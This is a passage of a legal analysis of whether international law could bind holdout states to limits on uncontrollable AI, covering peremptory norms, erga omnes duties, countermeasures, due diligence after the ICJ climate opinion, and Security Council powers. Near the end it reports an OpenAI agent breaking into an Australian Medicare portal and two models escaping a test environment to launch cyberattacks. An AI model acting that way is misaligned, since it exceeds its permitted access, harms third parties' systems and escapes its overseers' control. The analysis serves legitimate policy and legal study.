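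This is a very strong moral argument, but legally it has the same gap as the climate opinion, because it shows that states have a good reason to accept the ban and not that they have accepted it. Its basis is also uncertain if it relies on the right to life in general, which is not on the Commission's list. The strictest rules about that right concern arbitrary killing, and governments disagree about how much risk to life a state may permit before the result counts as arbitrary.

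The ban on genocide is a firmer starting point for a ban on dangerous AI, but it fits less well. Swazo and Islam (2024) make the closest existing argument in *The Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons in Light of the Prohibition of Genocide*. They argue that threatening or using nuclear weapons involves an intent to commit genocide and therefore violates peremptory norms. Nine of the world's roughly 195 countries have nuclear weapons, and Swazo and Islam argue that the rest form a qualified majority that can bind those nine without their agreement.

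Genocide, though, requires an intent to destroy a national, ethnic, racial or religious group as such, as the ICJ stressed in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. The existing norm already covers a state that deliberately uses AI to exterminate a people. But a company that trains an unsafe model, or a government that allows it, is trying to produce something useful and has no such intent, even if it is reckless towards all of humanity.

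The count of states is also too high, because it includes every country without nuclear weapons as a supporter of a total ban, and many of them are allies that rely on American weapons for their defence. The 122 states that adopted the nuclear ban treaty in 2017 were about 63 per cent of UN members. Their treaty lets a party withdraw if extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that no security interest can justify the weapons. An exit clause doesn't by itself show that a rule is optional, though, because states can also leave the Genocide Convention and nobody thinks this would free them to commit genocide.

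The argument from human survival is much older than the debate about AI, and its record on nuclear weapons also counts against an AI norm. Swazo and Islam recall the manifesto of July 1955 in which Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists warned that nuclear war might bring universal death. Some seventy years later, the nuclear-armed states openly reject the conclusion that survival makes a nuclear ban peremptory. If the argument has not persuaded them about a weapon whose effects everyone has seen, it is unlikely to persuade states about a danger that many governments still regard as speculative.

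A narrow ban on AI systems that nobody can control is more plausible as a peremptory norm than a ban on nuclear weapons. Nuclear-armed states believe their weapons protect them, and the ICJ could not find a customary ban in 1996 largely because so many states adhered to deterrence. An AI system that nobody can control protects nobody, so the narrow ban would not threaten any defence policy that a government could admit to, and it might attract China and the United States where a nuclear ban could not. But the Commission requires positive acceptance, and a lack of open opposition does not meet that standard. The narrow ban would also be easy for states to accept partly because each could go on denying that it applied to its own projects.

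Timing is another problem. Tladi observes that the best-known peremptory norms arose in response to particular horrors: the bans on aggressive war and genocide after the Second World War, and the ban on racial discrimination in reaction to apartheid. A norm against losing control of AI might form in the same way after a disaster that people survived, but that would be too late for the worst case, human extinction, which is the concern of the argument from extinction.

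A peremptory ban is most likely to matter against an isolated holdout. Suppose the United States, China and most other states adopted the narrow ban, wrote it into their laws and declared that it allowed no exceptions. A small state that had objected from the beginning, perhaps to attract developers, might be exempt if the ban were ordinary custom, but it would be bound if the ban were peremptory. A serious breach would also oblige other governments not to help maintain the resulting situation, which could mean stopping the supply of chips, though it would not entitle them to bomb the state's data centres.

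## Who may hold an outsider to a duty owed to every state?

When a holdout breaks a rule that binds it, someone has to be entitled to complain. Normally only the wronged state may do so. If a government jails a Belgian diplomat, Belgium has a claim and Brazil does not. This arrangement fails when a government massacres its own people, because no foreign state is a victim, or when it endangers the whole world, because every state is. International law deals with such cases through obligations *erga omnes* (Latin for "towards all"), which a state owes to the international community as a whole, so any state may object to a breach.

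The phrase *erga omnes* ("towards all") describes which states may demand that an obligation be performed, not which states it binds. Diplomatic immunity, for example, binds every state, but each host owes it only to the state that sent the diplomat. Calling a limit on AI an obligation *erga omnes* would therefore not bind a state that had not consented to it. The limit would first have to bind that state through custom or some other route, and only then would it matter which states could complain of a breach.

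### A remark in a case about an electricity company

The idea of a duty owed to every state comes from the International Court of Justice's *Barcelona Traction Light and Power Company Limited* (1970). The company was incorporated in Toronto and supplied electricity in Catalonia. After a Spanish court declared it bankrupt in 1948, Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders. The Court rejected the claim because any wrong was done to the company, which was Canadian.

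In paragraph 33 the Court contrasted claims like Belgium's, which depend on the victim's nationality, with a state's obligations towards the international community as a whole. It said those obligations concern all states, and that the rights involved are so important that every state has a legal interest in protecting them. Its examples in paragraph 34 are basic human rights, including protection from slavery and racial discrimination, and the bans on aggression and genocide. The Court did not need any of this to decide the case, because Belgium's claim did not involve an obligation of this kind.

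Many lawyers read the *Barcelona Traction* passage as an apology for the Court's 1966 judgment on South West Africa, now Namibia. Ethiopia and Liberia had sued South Africa over its rule there, where it applied apartheid. The judges split evenly, and the President's casting vote decided that the two states had no legal interest of their own in how South Africa treated the inhabitants. The Court also refused to recognise a general right to sue in the public interest. *Barcelona Traction* did not clearly reverse that ruling. In paragraph 91, the Court said that the worldwide human rights treaties do not entitle states to protect victims regardless of nationality. For decades it was unclear whether a "legal interest" included a right to go to court.

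### Peremptory norms and treaty duties

The examples in paragraph 34 overlap with the list of peremptory norms, and people often treat the two categories as one. A rule is peremptory if states cannot agree to set it aside, whereas *erga omnes* status concerns which states a duty is owed to. The International Law Commission's 2022 conclusions said that every peremptory norm gives rise to obligations *erga omnes*, but such obligations need not come from peremptory norms. The Commission's commentary mentions that certain rules on common spaces, such as the deep seabed, may create them without being peremptory, and in 2025 the ICJ described states' customary climate duties as *erga omnes* without calling them peremptory.

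Some treaties create similar duties that are owed only to the other parties. Under the Genocide Convention or the UN Convention against Torture, each party owes its duties to all the other parties together, so any of them may object to a breach. Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes partes*. A non-party does not owe them and cannot claim them. If 150 states made such a treaty to limit AI training, any member could hold another to the limit even if the breach did not harm it.

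### What an uninjured state may demand

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001) sets out the consequences of breaking international law in 59 articles. The articles are not a treaty, but courts and governments often cite them.

Article 42 defines an injured state, which has the fullest rights. A state is injured by the breach of a duty owed to it individually. It is also injured by the breach of a duty owed to a group of states or to the whole community if the breach specially affects it, as when illegal dumping at sea poisons one country's beaches. The same is true if the breach radically changes the position of all the other states to which the duty is owed. For this last kind of breach, the Commission had disarmament treaties in mind, since each party disarms only because the others do,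 and one party's cheating undermines everyone's reason to comply.

Under Article 48, a state that is not injured may still invoke another state's responsibility if the duty protects a collective interest of a group to which the uninjured state belongs, or if the other state owes the duty to the international community as a whole. The Commission avoided the term *erga omnes*, partly because people confused it with duties owed to all of a treaty's parties. An uninjured state may demand that the breach stop and ask for assurances that it won't happen again. It may also demand reparation, but only for the injured state or the people whom the duty protects. The Commission admitted that this right to demand reparation went somewhat beyond existing law.

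If the demand fails, the next step is pressure, and its legality depends on the kind. Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter announced in January 1980 that the United States would withhold 17 million tons of grain that Soviet buyers had ordered. He let through the 8 million tons that a 1975 agreement guaranteed. Because no treaty promised the rest, the United States needed no legal justification for refusing to sell it. The Soviet Union bought much of what it needed elsewhere, notably from Argentina, and President Reagan lifted the embargo in 1981.

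A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act that is lawful as a reply to another state's breach. In 1978 France stopped the American airline Pan Am from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States claimed that this violated the two countries' 1946 air agreement and moved to bar Air France's flights to Los Angeles, which the same agreement protected. An arbitral tribunal upheld the American response. According to the International Law Commission, countermeasures may aim only to end the breach and obtain reparation, not to punish. They must also be proportionate, and they may never involve force or violate peremptory norms.

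### Why the Commission left countermeasures open

The Commission's articles clearly allow an injured state to take countermeasures, but they do not settle whether an uninjured state may. A draft from 2000 would have let any state take them against serious breaches, in the interest of the victims. Some governments objected that powerful states would appoint themselves enforcers. The final Article 54 says only that the chapter on countermeasures does not affect the right of a state that may invoke responsibility under Article 48 to take "lawful measures". Because the dispute was about which measures are lawful, this wording is consistent with both positions.

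The Commission had found some examples of uninjured states taking such measures. In 1986, for instance, the United States ended South African Airways' landing rights because of apartheid, without giving the year's notice that an aviation agreement required. But the Commission judged the practice sparse and limited mostly to Western countries, so it found no clearly recognised right to take such measures.

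The practice has grown since then. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze roughly $300 billion of its central bank's reserves, although Russia had not attacked their countries. They have seldom justified the freeze legally as a countermeasure on Ukraine's behalf, which makes it weaker evidence that states have such a right. Governments that address the point disagree. In 2019 Estonia's president argued that uninjured states may take countermeasures to help the victim of a cyberattack, and the same year the French defence ministry rejected the idea. So far there is much less *opinio juris*, the belief that the law permits such measures, than practice. No ICJ judgment has settled the question. Kress (2022), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, noted that countermeasures for breaches of this kind were not before the Court in the case about the Rohingya.

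### No court without consent

A state's right to complain also does not guarantee that a court will hear its case. The ICJ can hear a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, through a general declaration, a treaty clause or an agreement for the particular case.

Portugal ran into this limit over East Timor, its former colony, which Indonesia had invaded in 1975. In 1989 Australia and Indonesia agreed to share the oil and gas under the sea between Australia and East Timor. Portugal, which the UN still treated as the territory's administering power, sued Australia for violating the East Timorese people's right to self-determination. In 1995 the Court accepted that this right has an *erga omnes* character but declined to decide the case, because it could not judge Australia's treaty without first ruling on whether Indonesia was lawfully in East Timor, and Indonesia had not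 accepted its jurisdiction. It said that the *erga omnes* character of a norm and the rule of consent to jurisdiction are "two different things". A United Nations report on the International Law Commission's 2025 session lists the case among those in which the Court recognised an *erga omnes* obligation only in passing.

The same reasoning would protect a holdout's suppliers. If a state sued a chip exporter for helping a holdout break a duty on AI safety, the Court would first have to decide whether the holdout had broken that duty, which it could not do in the holdout's absence.

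The Rwandan case of 2006 showed that a rule's peremptory status does not give a court jurisdiction. Article IX of the Genocide Convention sends disputes to the ICJ, but Rwanda had excluded that article by a reservation when it joined. The Democratic Republic of the Congo argued that a state could not escape judgment on genocide in this way. The Court replied that the reservation excluded only its jurisdiction and left Rwanda's duties under the Convention intact. In a joint opinion, five judges doubted that such reservations should always be acceptable. The United States and China also have reservations to Article IX, and neither accepts the Court's general jurisdiction. The Marshall Islands faced a similar obstacle when it tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states over disarmament, because only three had accepted that jurisdiction.

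### Suing without being injured

Where consent does exist, the Court now lets uninjured states sue. It first clearly ruled this way in *Belgium v. Senegal* in 2012. Hissène Habré, whose government in Chad had tortured and killed thousands of people, had lived in Senegal since losing power in 1990. The Convention against Torture requires a state to extradite a suspected torturer or submit the case for prosecution, and Senegal had done neither. Belgium said it was specially affected because some of the complainants in its courts were Belgian.

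The Court did not need that argument, because every party had a common interest in Senegal's compliance, and being a party was enough to bring a claim. It reasoned that if it required a special interest, in many cases no state could sue. It held that Senegal had breached the Convention, and in 2016 a special court in Dakar sentenced Habré to life in prison. The Court found that it had no jurisdiction over Belgium's claim that Senegal had also broken customary law, because the two governments had no dispute about custom when Belgium filed its case.

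Judge Xue of China dissented, arguing that an interest in seeing a treaty kept is not the same as a right to sue over it, and that the majority had moved too quickly from one to the other. Her objection has some force, because states accept duties more readily than they accept being taken to court, as the reservations to Article IX show. But accepting it would leave a government that abuses its own citizens almost immune from suit, and the Court's ruling applies only where both states have already agreed to judicial settlement.

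The Gambia's case against Myanmar was a harder test of the principle, because The Gambia had no link to the events. In 2017 Myanmar's army attacked Rohingya villages in Rakhine State, and more than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia sued in November 2019 with the backing of the 57-member Organisation of Islamic Cooperation. According to the IIMM's *ICJ*, an account by the UN body that collects evidence of crimes in Myanmar, jurisdiction came from Article IX of the Genocide Convention, which Myanmar ratified in 1956. Myanmar replied that only a specially affected state could sue. That state was Bangladesh, but it had made a reservation to Article IX.

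In *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022), the International Court of Justice rejected this argument and allowed the case to proceed. The vote on jurisdiction was fifteen to one, with Judge Xue again dissenting, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*.

The Court decided the merits on 19 November 2026. By nine votes to six, it held that Myanmar had committed genocide, its first such finding against any state. The six dissenters disagreed mainly with how the majority had inferred an intent to destroy the group, according to the law firm Akin's analysis, *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026).

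The ruling on remedies may matter most for outsiders. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) treats The Gambia's standing to request remedies separately from its standing to sue. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) explains that the Court held The Gambia could seek reparation for the Rohingya although it was not itself injured. The Court ordered Myanmar to let displaced Rohingya return safely, to compensate them for losses that return cannot repair, and to report within two years. The judgment supports the part of Article 48 that the Commission had thought somewhat ahead of the law.

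A judgment does not guarantee compliance. The day after the judgment, Myanmar's presidential spokeswoman called it unfair, according to AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026). The Court also found that Myanmar had disobeyed its 2020 order to preserve evidence.

Both successful claimants relied on a treaty that the defendant had joined and that gave the Court jurisdiction. No uninjured state appears to have won at the ICJ on a customary duty alone. The rulings would help the members of an AI treaty more than they would threaten a state outside it. With a clause like Article IX, any member could sue any other over a breach, even one that did not affect it. That would strengthen the treaty among its members but give reluctant governments another reason not to join.

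### What other states could do to a holdout

Suppose custom came to include the narrow ban on AI systems that nobody can control, as a duty owed to the international community as a whole, and a holdout broke it. Any government could then demand that the holdout shut the system down and guarantee not to build another, and the holdout could not object that its AI policy was a purely domestic matter. If the system had already caused damage abroad, any government could also claim reparation for the victims.

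Most of the states that lead AI development have not accepted the ICJ's jurisdiction, so states would usually argue the point in diplomatic notes and in the UN General Assembly.

Other states could also refuse to sell chips, share research or host the holdout's companies, where no agreement obliged them to do these things. They could do this without any *erga omnes* duty, since retorsion does not depend on a breach. But trade treaties limit retorsion. World Trade Organization rules generally forbid members to ban exports to one another, and a holdout would dispute whether the exception for security interests applied. If it did not, an export ban would have to be justified as a countermeasure, and the gap in Article 54 would matter.

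The exporting states could then argue that they were injured themselves. An uncontrollable system might threaten every state's population, and one state's breach might destroy the others' reason for restraint, as cheating does under a disarmament treaty. Article 42 allows this argument because it covers duties owed to the international community as well as treaty duties. The argument is probably their best route to countermeasures, though the Commission meant this category of injury to be narrow. The holdout would answer that its system was safe and the harm hypothetical. States take countermeasures at their own risk, so if a court later found no breach, the export ban would itself be unlawful.

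No version of the duty would entitle other states to use force. The UN Charter forbids it except in self-defence or with the Security Council's authorisation, and neither Article 48 nor Article 54 of the articles on state responsibility adds an exception.

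## Do states outside a treaty still owe duties on shared dangers?

Customary international law requires every state, even one that has signed no treaty on the problem, to take diligent care that activities under its control do not cause significant harm abroad. In 2025 the ICJ explained what this duty to prevent harm requires of states outside the climate treaties. Treaties and UN resolutions also call some shared dangers a common concern of humankind, meaning that all states have a legitimate interest in them.

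### Common concern and common heritage

In 1988 Malta asked the UN General Assembly to declare the climate part of the common heritage of mankind, a principle Malta had earlier proposed for the deep seabed. Other governments preferred a weaker phrase. That December the Assembly passed resolution 43/53 without a vote, recognising climate change as a "common concern of mankind" because the climate is essential to life on Earth.

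Unlike common heritage, common concern applies to a problem and does not affect who owns resources. The difference mattered in the negotiations for the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity, because countries with rich forests did not want to give up control of their plants and animals. The Convention's preamble calls the conservation of biological diversity a common concern of humankind and reaffirms that states have sovereign rights over their own biological resources. The 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and the 2015 Paris Agreement apply the phrase to climate change. All three treaties place it in the preamble, which helps lawyers interpret a treaty but normally creates no duties.

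Shinya Murase of Japan, who led the International Law Commission's work on protecting the atmosphere, wanted to include the phrase "common concern of humankind." In 2015 his colleagues chose "pressing concern of the international community as a whole" instead, because they thought the legal consequences of common concern were unclear. The Commission's final guidelines of 2021 do call atmospheric pollution and degradation a common concern of humankind, but only in the preamble. The guideline on states' obligation to protect the atmosphere relies on due diligence, which is part of the duty to prevent harm.

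In a 2021 book he edited, Thomas Cottier, a Swiss scholar of trade law, argued that common concern should become a legal principle that creates duties. States would have to cooperate on a common concern and act on it at home, even where no treaty required it. They would also have to respond to states that took advantage of others' efforts, if necessary by restricting trade. Cottier would apply the principle only to problems that would threaten peace and stability if left unsolved, and he presents it partly as a proposal for how the law should develop.

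On the more cautious view, treating a problem as a common concern only makes it a proper subject of international interest. A government can no longer dismiss foreign criticism of its emissions as interference in its domestic affairs, but other rules determine what it must do about those emissions.

The cautious view describes present law better. Governments chose the phrase "common concern" partly because it committed them to little. The ICJ gave Cottier some support in 2025, when it called climate change a common concern and said in the next sentence that cooperation was a legal obligation. But it had derived that obligation from the UN Charter, other international instruments and state practice, not from the phrase. Cottier's trade measures would also raise the unsettled question of whether states that have not been injured may take countermeasures.

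### From a smelter to the atmosphere

The duty to prevent harm to other states began with a dispute between Canada and the United States. In the 1920s and 1930s, sulphur dioxide from a smelter at Trail, British Columbia, drifted down the Columbia valley into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. The two countries agreed to arbitrate, and in 1941 the tribunal held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes injury by fumes in another state, if the injury is serious and the evidence is "clear and convincing". The smelter belonged to a private company, but the tribunal held Canada responsible and set limits on how the smelter could operate.

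The ICJ stated a broader rule in *Corfu Channel* (1949), that a state must not knowingly allow others to use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. In October 1946 two British destroyers had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but held it responsible because Albania must have known about them and had not warned the ships.

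Later cases turned this into a duty to take precautions before harm occurs. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ said that states must ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states and of areas beyond national control, such as the high seas. In a 2010 ruling on a pulp mill that Uruguay had authorised on its border river with Argentina, it said that a state must use "all the means at its disposal" to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The court found that Uruguay had failed to notify Argentina properly, but did not find that it had broken its duties to prevent pollution. Harm therefore does not by itself show that a state broke the duty to take precautions, and a state can break procedural duties without causing any harm.

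### The ICJ's opinion on climate change

In March 2023 the General Assembly, after a campaign led by Vanuatu, asked the ICJ what international law requires states to do about greenhouse gas emissions. The judges answered unanimously on 23 July 2025 (United Nations, *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice*, 2025). The Court rejected some governments' argument that the climate treaties displaced the general rules. It also rejected other governments' argument that the duty to prevent harm covered only direct damage from one country to another, relying on its 1996 opinion to show that the duty extends to global environmental problems.

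The duty arises when there is a risk of significant harm, even if none has occurred. The Court considered both the probability and the severity of harm, so a state must take more care as the harm becomes more likely and more serious. The duty applies even though no country's emissions alone cause climate change.

A state must meet the duty with due diligence. It must do what it reasonably can to prevent the harm, but it need not guarantee success. In paragraphs 280 to 300 the Court set out what this involves:

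- A state needs laws, administrative procedures and enforcement that cover private companies as well as public bodies.
- It must seek the scientific information it needs to judge the risk. The standard rises when scientists generally recognise that serious harm is highly probable.
- It must take account of current international standards, including some that are not legally binding.
- A rich state with a capable government must do more than a poor one, although no state is exempt.
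- It may not use scientific uncertainty as a reason to delay, and it fails the test if it disregards plausible signs of danger.
- It must assess risks in advance, with an environmental impact assessment for particularly significant projects.
- It must notify and consult other states where this is necessary to work out how to prevent the harm.

These elements set an objective standard, so a government cannot meet it just by declaring its own efforts sufficient. For climate change, the Court called the standard "stringent" because the risk is scientifically established beyond dispute and affects every state.

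### What non-parties owe

The Court held that customary duties are the same for every state, whether or not it has joined the climate treaties. But the treaties help show what diligence requires. A state that complies with them fully and in good faith probably also complies, in substance, with its customary duties, though the Court did not treat this as guaranteed.

In paragraph 315 the Court applied this reasoning to non-parties. A non-party that cooperates with the parties much as a member would may, in certain instances, fulfil its customary duties that way. If it does not cooperate in this way, it has "the full burden" of showing that its policies comply with custom.

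This rule is unusual because a state that alleges a breach must normally prove it. The Court did not explain how the burden would work in a lawsuit. It also treated the conduct of treaty parties as an expression of custom, although it had discounted such conduct in the North Sea cases in 1969. The two positions are compatible because Denmark and the Netherlands needed the treaty practice to prove that a customary rule existed, whereas in 2025 the rule already existed and the treaties only helped to define it. Still, the result brings non-parties closer to the obligations they refused. Custom does not require them to file national climate plans on the Paris Agreement's timetable, but it may require a comparable effort.

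Markus Gehring, in *When Custom Binds All States* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), finds it hard to see how a non-party could comply without participating fully in the climate regime or at least cooperating closely with its members. The Court was slightly less strict, since it left a non-party free to prove its compliance in other ways.

The Court also held that states owe the duty to prevent significant harm to the climate *erga omnes*, because all states share an interest in global commons such as the atmosphere and the high seas. Gehring reports that Judge Tladi found the Court's treatment of *erga omnes* duties inconsistent. In a 2024 opinion on the occupied Palestinian territory, the Court had linked the breach of such duties to consequences that the International Law Commission reserves for peremptory norms, such as a duty not to recognise the resulting situation. In the climate opinion, it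 omitted those consequences without explanation.

The Court's opinion does not decide whether any particular state had broken the law or how much compensation any state might owe. The Court held that a state can be responsible without having caused damage, and that causation matters only when another state claims reparation. The claimant would then have to show a sufficiently direct and certain link between the breach and its own loss. The Court thought a claimant could show this for climate damage, but left it to be judged case by case.

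The court also did not decide whether leaving the climate treaties, or never joining them, can itself violate the customary duty to cooperate. It said only that states need not conclude treaties but must make good-faith efforts towards collective action. The advisory opinion is not binding, but it is strong evidence of what the law is.

### The United States outside the Paris Agreement

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. The first withdrawal took effect on 4 November 2020, and the country rejoined in February 2021. The second took effect on 27 January 2026, according to Meia Hora's *COP30 fortaleceu multilateralismo, diz Corrêa do Lago* (2026). The Trump administration has also decided to leave the older UNFCCC, and EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026) reports that this exit is due in 2027. In late 2026, the country was therefore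 outside the Paris Agreement but still had duties under the UNFCCC.

André Corrêa do Lago, the Brazilian diplomat who presided over the 2025 UN climate conference, said in November 2026 that no other country had left the Paris Agreement or asked to leave the UNFCCC. This matters legally because the Court's reasoning about non-parties depends on the general practice of states that keep to the treaties. If many large emitters had also left, that practice would be weaker evidence of what custom requires.

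The American record looks poor by the Court's standard, which demands most from rich and capable states. US emissions rose by 133 million tonnes in 2025, far more than any other country's, according to a UN Environment Programme report covered in the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. is a big reason for the world losing ground* (2026). The report attributed the rise to growing electricity demand and a rebound in coal power. According to passages quoted by the campaigning news site Common Dreams in *UN Report Shows How Killing Progress on Climate Pollution* (2026), Congress had repealed most of the climate measures in the 2022 Inflation Reduction Act, and the government had rolled back rules on power plants, vehicles and methane. The report now projects US emissions in 2030 almost 0.9 billion tonnes higher than under the previous administration's policies, although opponents are challenging many of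 the changes in court.

A single year's rise in emissions does not prove a breach, because emissions can grow despite real effort to cut them. The repeals are better evidence because they are acts of the state. The Court said that granting fossil fuel exploration licences or subsidies may be part of a wrongful failure to protect the climate.

*World Court Details Countries' Climate Obligations* (2025), a Congressional Research Service briefing for American legislators, mentions one possible defence, the exemption for persistent objectors. That defence looks weak, because the United States was the claimant in the Trail Smelter case and can hardly say that it always opposed the duty to prevent harm. It could say that it opposed only extending that duty to climate change. But the Court treated climate change as a new application of an existing rule, and on that view the objection came too late.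 The objection is more plausible if the Court in fact made new law in 2025.

The Congressional Research Service also notes that the climate treaties do not oblige parties to accept an international court's jurisdiction, and that American courts cannot necessarily enforce customary duties. So although the United States is probably failing to meet a legal duty, other states have no obvious court in which to prove it.

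### An AI agent on an Australian government portal

No treaty with worldwide membership calls the dangers of AI a common concern of humankind. If general international law already imposes a duty on the home states of AI developers, the most likely one is the duty to prevent harm. An incident in June 2026 shows what that duty might involve.

OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, had given an AI agent a research task on public medicine spending. AI agents are models that can use tools, such as a web browser, to complete a task without step-by-step instructions. This one was internal and lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents that the Australian government released to parliament. The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from a national health institute.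 Early on 19 June, Australian time, it hacked into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files.

OpenAI discovered the break-in in August while reviewing billions of past training and evaluation runs. The discovery came 54 days after the break-in, and the company took another 30 days to tell the government (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). On 10 September it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public, and officials saw the message the next day. The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email.

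The harm appears to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed under questioning by an Australian parliamentary inquiry that the government might not have discovered the breach without the company's email. He also said OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner.

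The United States did not commit the break-in, because OpenAI is a private company and nothing suggests that the government directed it. But the ICJ said in its climate opinion that a state is responsible for its own failure to regulate private actors. If the same approach applied here, the question would be what the American government should have done to control this kind of testing.

Before June, a diligent home state would have required developers to assess the risks of such tests, restrict the agent's internet access and watch for attempts to get past security controls. An agent on the open internet can reach a foreign server as easily as a domestic one, so the tests posed a risk to other countries from the start.

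After the break-in, a diligent state would have required the company to report it promptly, then told the Australian government directly, investigated, and checked whether the company had fixed the problem. The actual response fell furthest short at this stage, since the company waited 30 days after the discovery and then wrote to a general inbox. Australia is now considering mandatory reporting of such incidents. A reporting rule in the home state would help more, because the developer there holds the records and may be the only one who knows that anything happened.

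The United States probably did not break the duty to prevent harm through this incident alone. The damage does not seem significant, and there is no sign that American officials knew about the intrusion before OpenAI disclosed it. The wider pattern is more serious, since OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents in which its agents acted in unintended ways.

### Objections to extending the duty to AI

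The ICJ derived the environmental duty of prevention from the general principle in *Corfu Channel*, a case about mines and shipping. This weakens the most basic objection to applying the duty to other dangers, which is that its detailed form comes from environmental law. It would also be odd if a state had to control fumes crossing its border but could ignore a cyberattack it knew someone was launching from its territory.

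Governments have not clearly accepted the same duty of prevention for computers. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert guide to the law on cyber operations, recognises a duty to act against seriously harmful operations that a state knows or should know about. The experts declined to add a general duty to take preventive measures. France, Germany and the Netherlands regard due diligence in cyberspace as legally binding, while Britain and Israel doubt that a specific customary rule exists. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing cross-border harm cover only harm from an activity's physical consequences, so they would more easily cover an explosion caused by an AI system than the copying of files.

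States that are home to AI developers therefore already have a duty to stop serious misuse of their territory when they know about it. A duty to license, assess and monitor AI development in advance would be a reasonable extension of the climate opinion, but it is not yet established law.

Another objection is that a state can only guard against harm it can foresee. In July 2026 two OpenAI models left a closed test environment and carried out cyberattacks that the developers had not anticipated, according to eNCA's *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* (2026). A home state could likewise say that it did not foresee the June break-in. By August this defence was much weaker, because the July attack had become public and the ICJ's test requires states to act on plausible signs of danger.

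Foreseeability is harder to establish for the gravest risks, such as an AI system that escapes human control. For climate change, the ICJ could rely on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose main summaries governments approve line by line. No scientific body on AI has comparable standing, and researchers disagree about how likely a loss of control is. A court might therefore set a less demanding standard for AI than for climate change, but it could still require precautions, since the ICJ said that states should not delay action merely because the science is uncertain.

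Proof is also a problem. It is easier to show who caused the harm in the portal case than with climate change, because one company's agent entered one server. But the evidence was in OpenAI's records, and Australia depended on the company to disclose it. In *Corfu Channel* the ICJ allowed Britain to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence because Albania had exclusive control of its waters. States that cannot inspect a foreign data centre could ask for similar treatment. For a disaster that has not happened yet, a claimant would not need to prove damage, but it would have to show that the home state had disregarded a risk whose size experts dispute.

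Even if the duty does cover AI, a state outside an AI treaty could go on building advanced systems, because due diligence lets a state pursue a risky activity if it takes adequate care. The duty would come close to a prohibition only where no adequate precaution was available, for example if nobody knew how to control a system once it was running. The treaty's safety standards could help to show what care the holdout owed, and a court that followed the climate opinion might make the holdout prove that its own precautions were sufficient. That would require very wide membership and general compliance, as the climate treaties have, which a dozen states could not achieve by themselves.

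## Can the UN Security Council impose a rule on every state?

The UN Security Council can bind almost every state at once, including those that object, because all 193 members of the United Nations have agreed to carry out its decisions. China, France, Russia, Britain and the United States are permanent members of the Council, and the General Assembly elects the other ten members for two-year terms. The Council usually acts against particular governments or armed groups. In 2001 and 2004, however, it made general rules for all states, and lawyers disagree about whether it had the power to do so.

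### Where the power comes from

In Article 24 of the UN Charter, members give the Security Council primary responsibility for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25 they agree to "accept and carry out" its decisions. To use its enforcement powers under Chapter VII, the Council must first determine, under Article 39, that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, transport and communications, or take military action under Article 42. Under Article 103 a member's Charter obligations prevail over its other treaty obligations, so a trade agreement with the target does not excuse a member from applying an embargo.

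A decision needs nine votes, and any permanent member can veto it by voting against it. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, the ICJ said that members must comply even if they voted against a decision or had no seat on the Council, because otherwise the Council could not do its job. In June 2010, for example, Brazil and Turkey voted against new sanctions on Iran over its nuclear programme. The sanctions passed, and two months later Brazil's president signed a decree applying them.

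The Council can also impose obligations on a state that is not party to the relevant treaty. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, and governments disputed whether its withdrawal was valid. After North Korea's first nuclear test in October 2006, the Council ordered it to abandon nuclear weapons. As a UN member, it had to obey whether or not it was still a party to the NPT. It nevertheless carried out five more tests over the next eleven years.

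A Security Council resolution can contain requests as well as orders. To identify the orders, lawyers look for the word "decides" and for a reference to Chapter VII of the UN Charter. "Calls upon" is normally a request. The Council did not refer to Chapter VII in resolution 1172, its response to the Indian and Pakistani nuclear tests of 1998.

### Resolution 1373 on terrorism

The orders to Iran and North Korea each named one state and responded to something it had done. Resolution 1373, which the Council adopted unanimously on 28 September 2001, named no state and had no end date. It treated any act of international terrorism as a threat to the peace. It required every state to make financing terrorism a crime, freeze terrorists' funds and deny them refuge.

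Much of this came from a 1999 treaty against terrorist financing that only four states had ratified and that was not yet in force. The Council thus imposed on all UN members duties that almost none of them had yet accepted by treaty. Because it left out the treaty's definition of the crime, governments had wide freedom to decide whom to call a terrorist.

### Resolution 1540 on weapons of mass destruction

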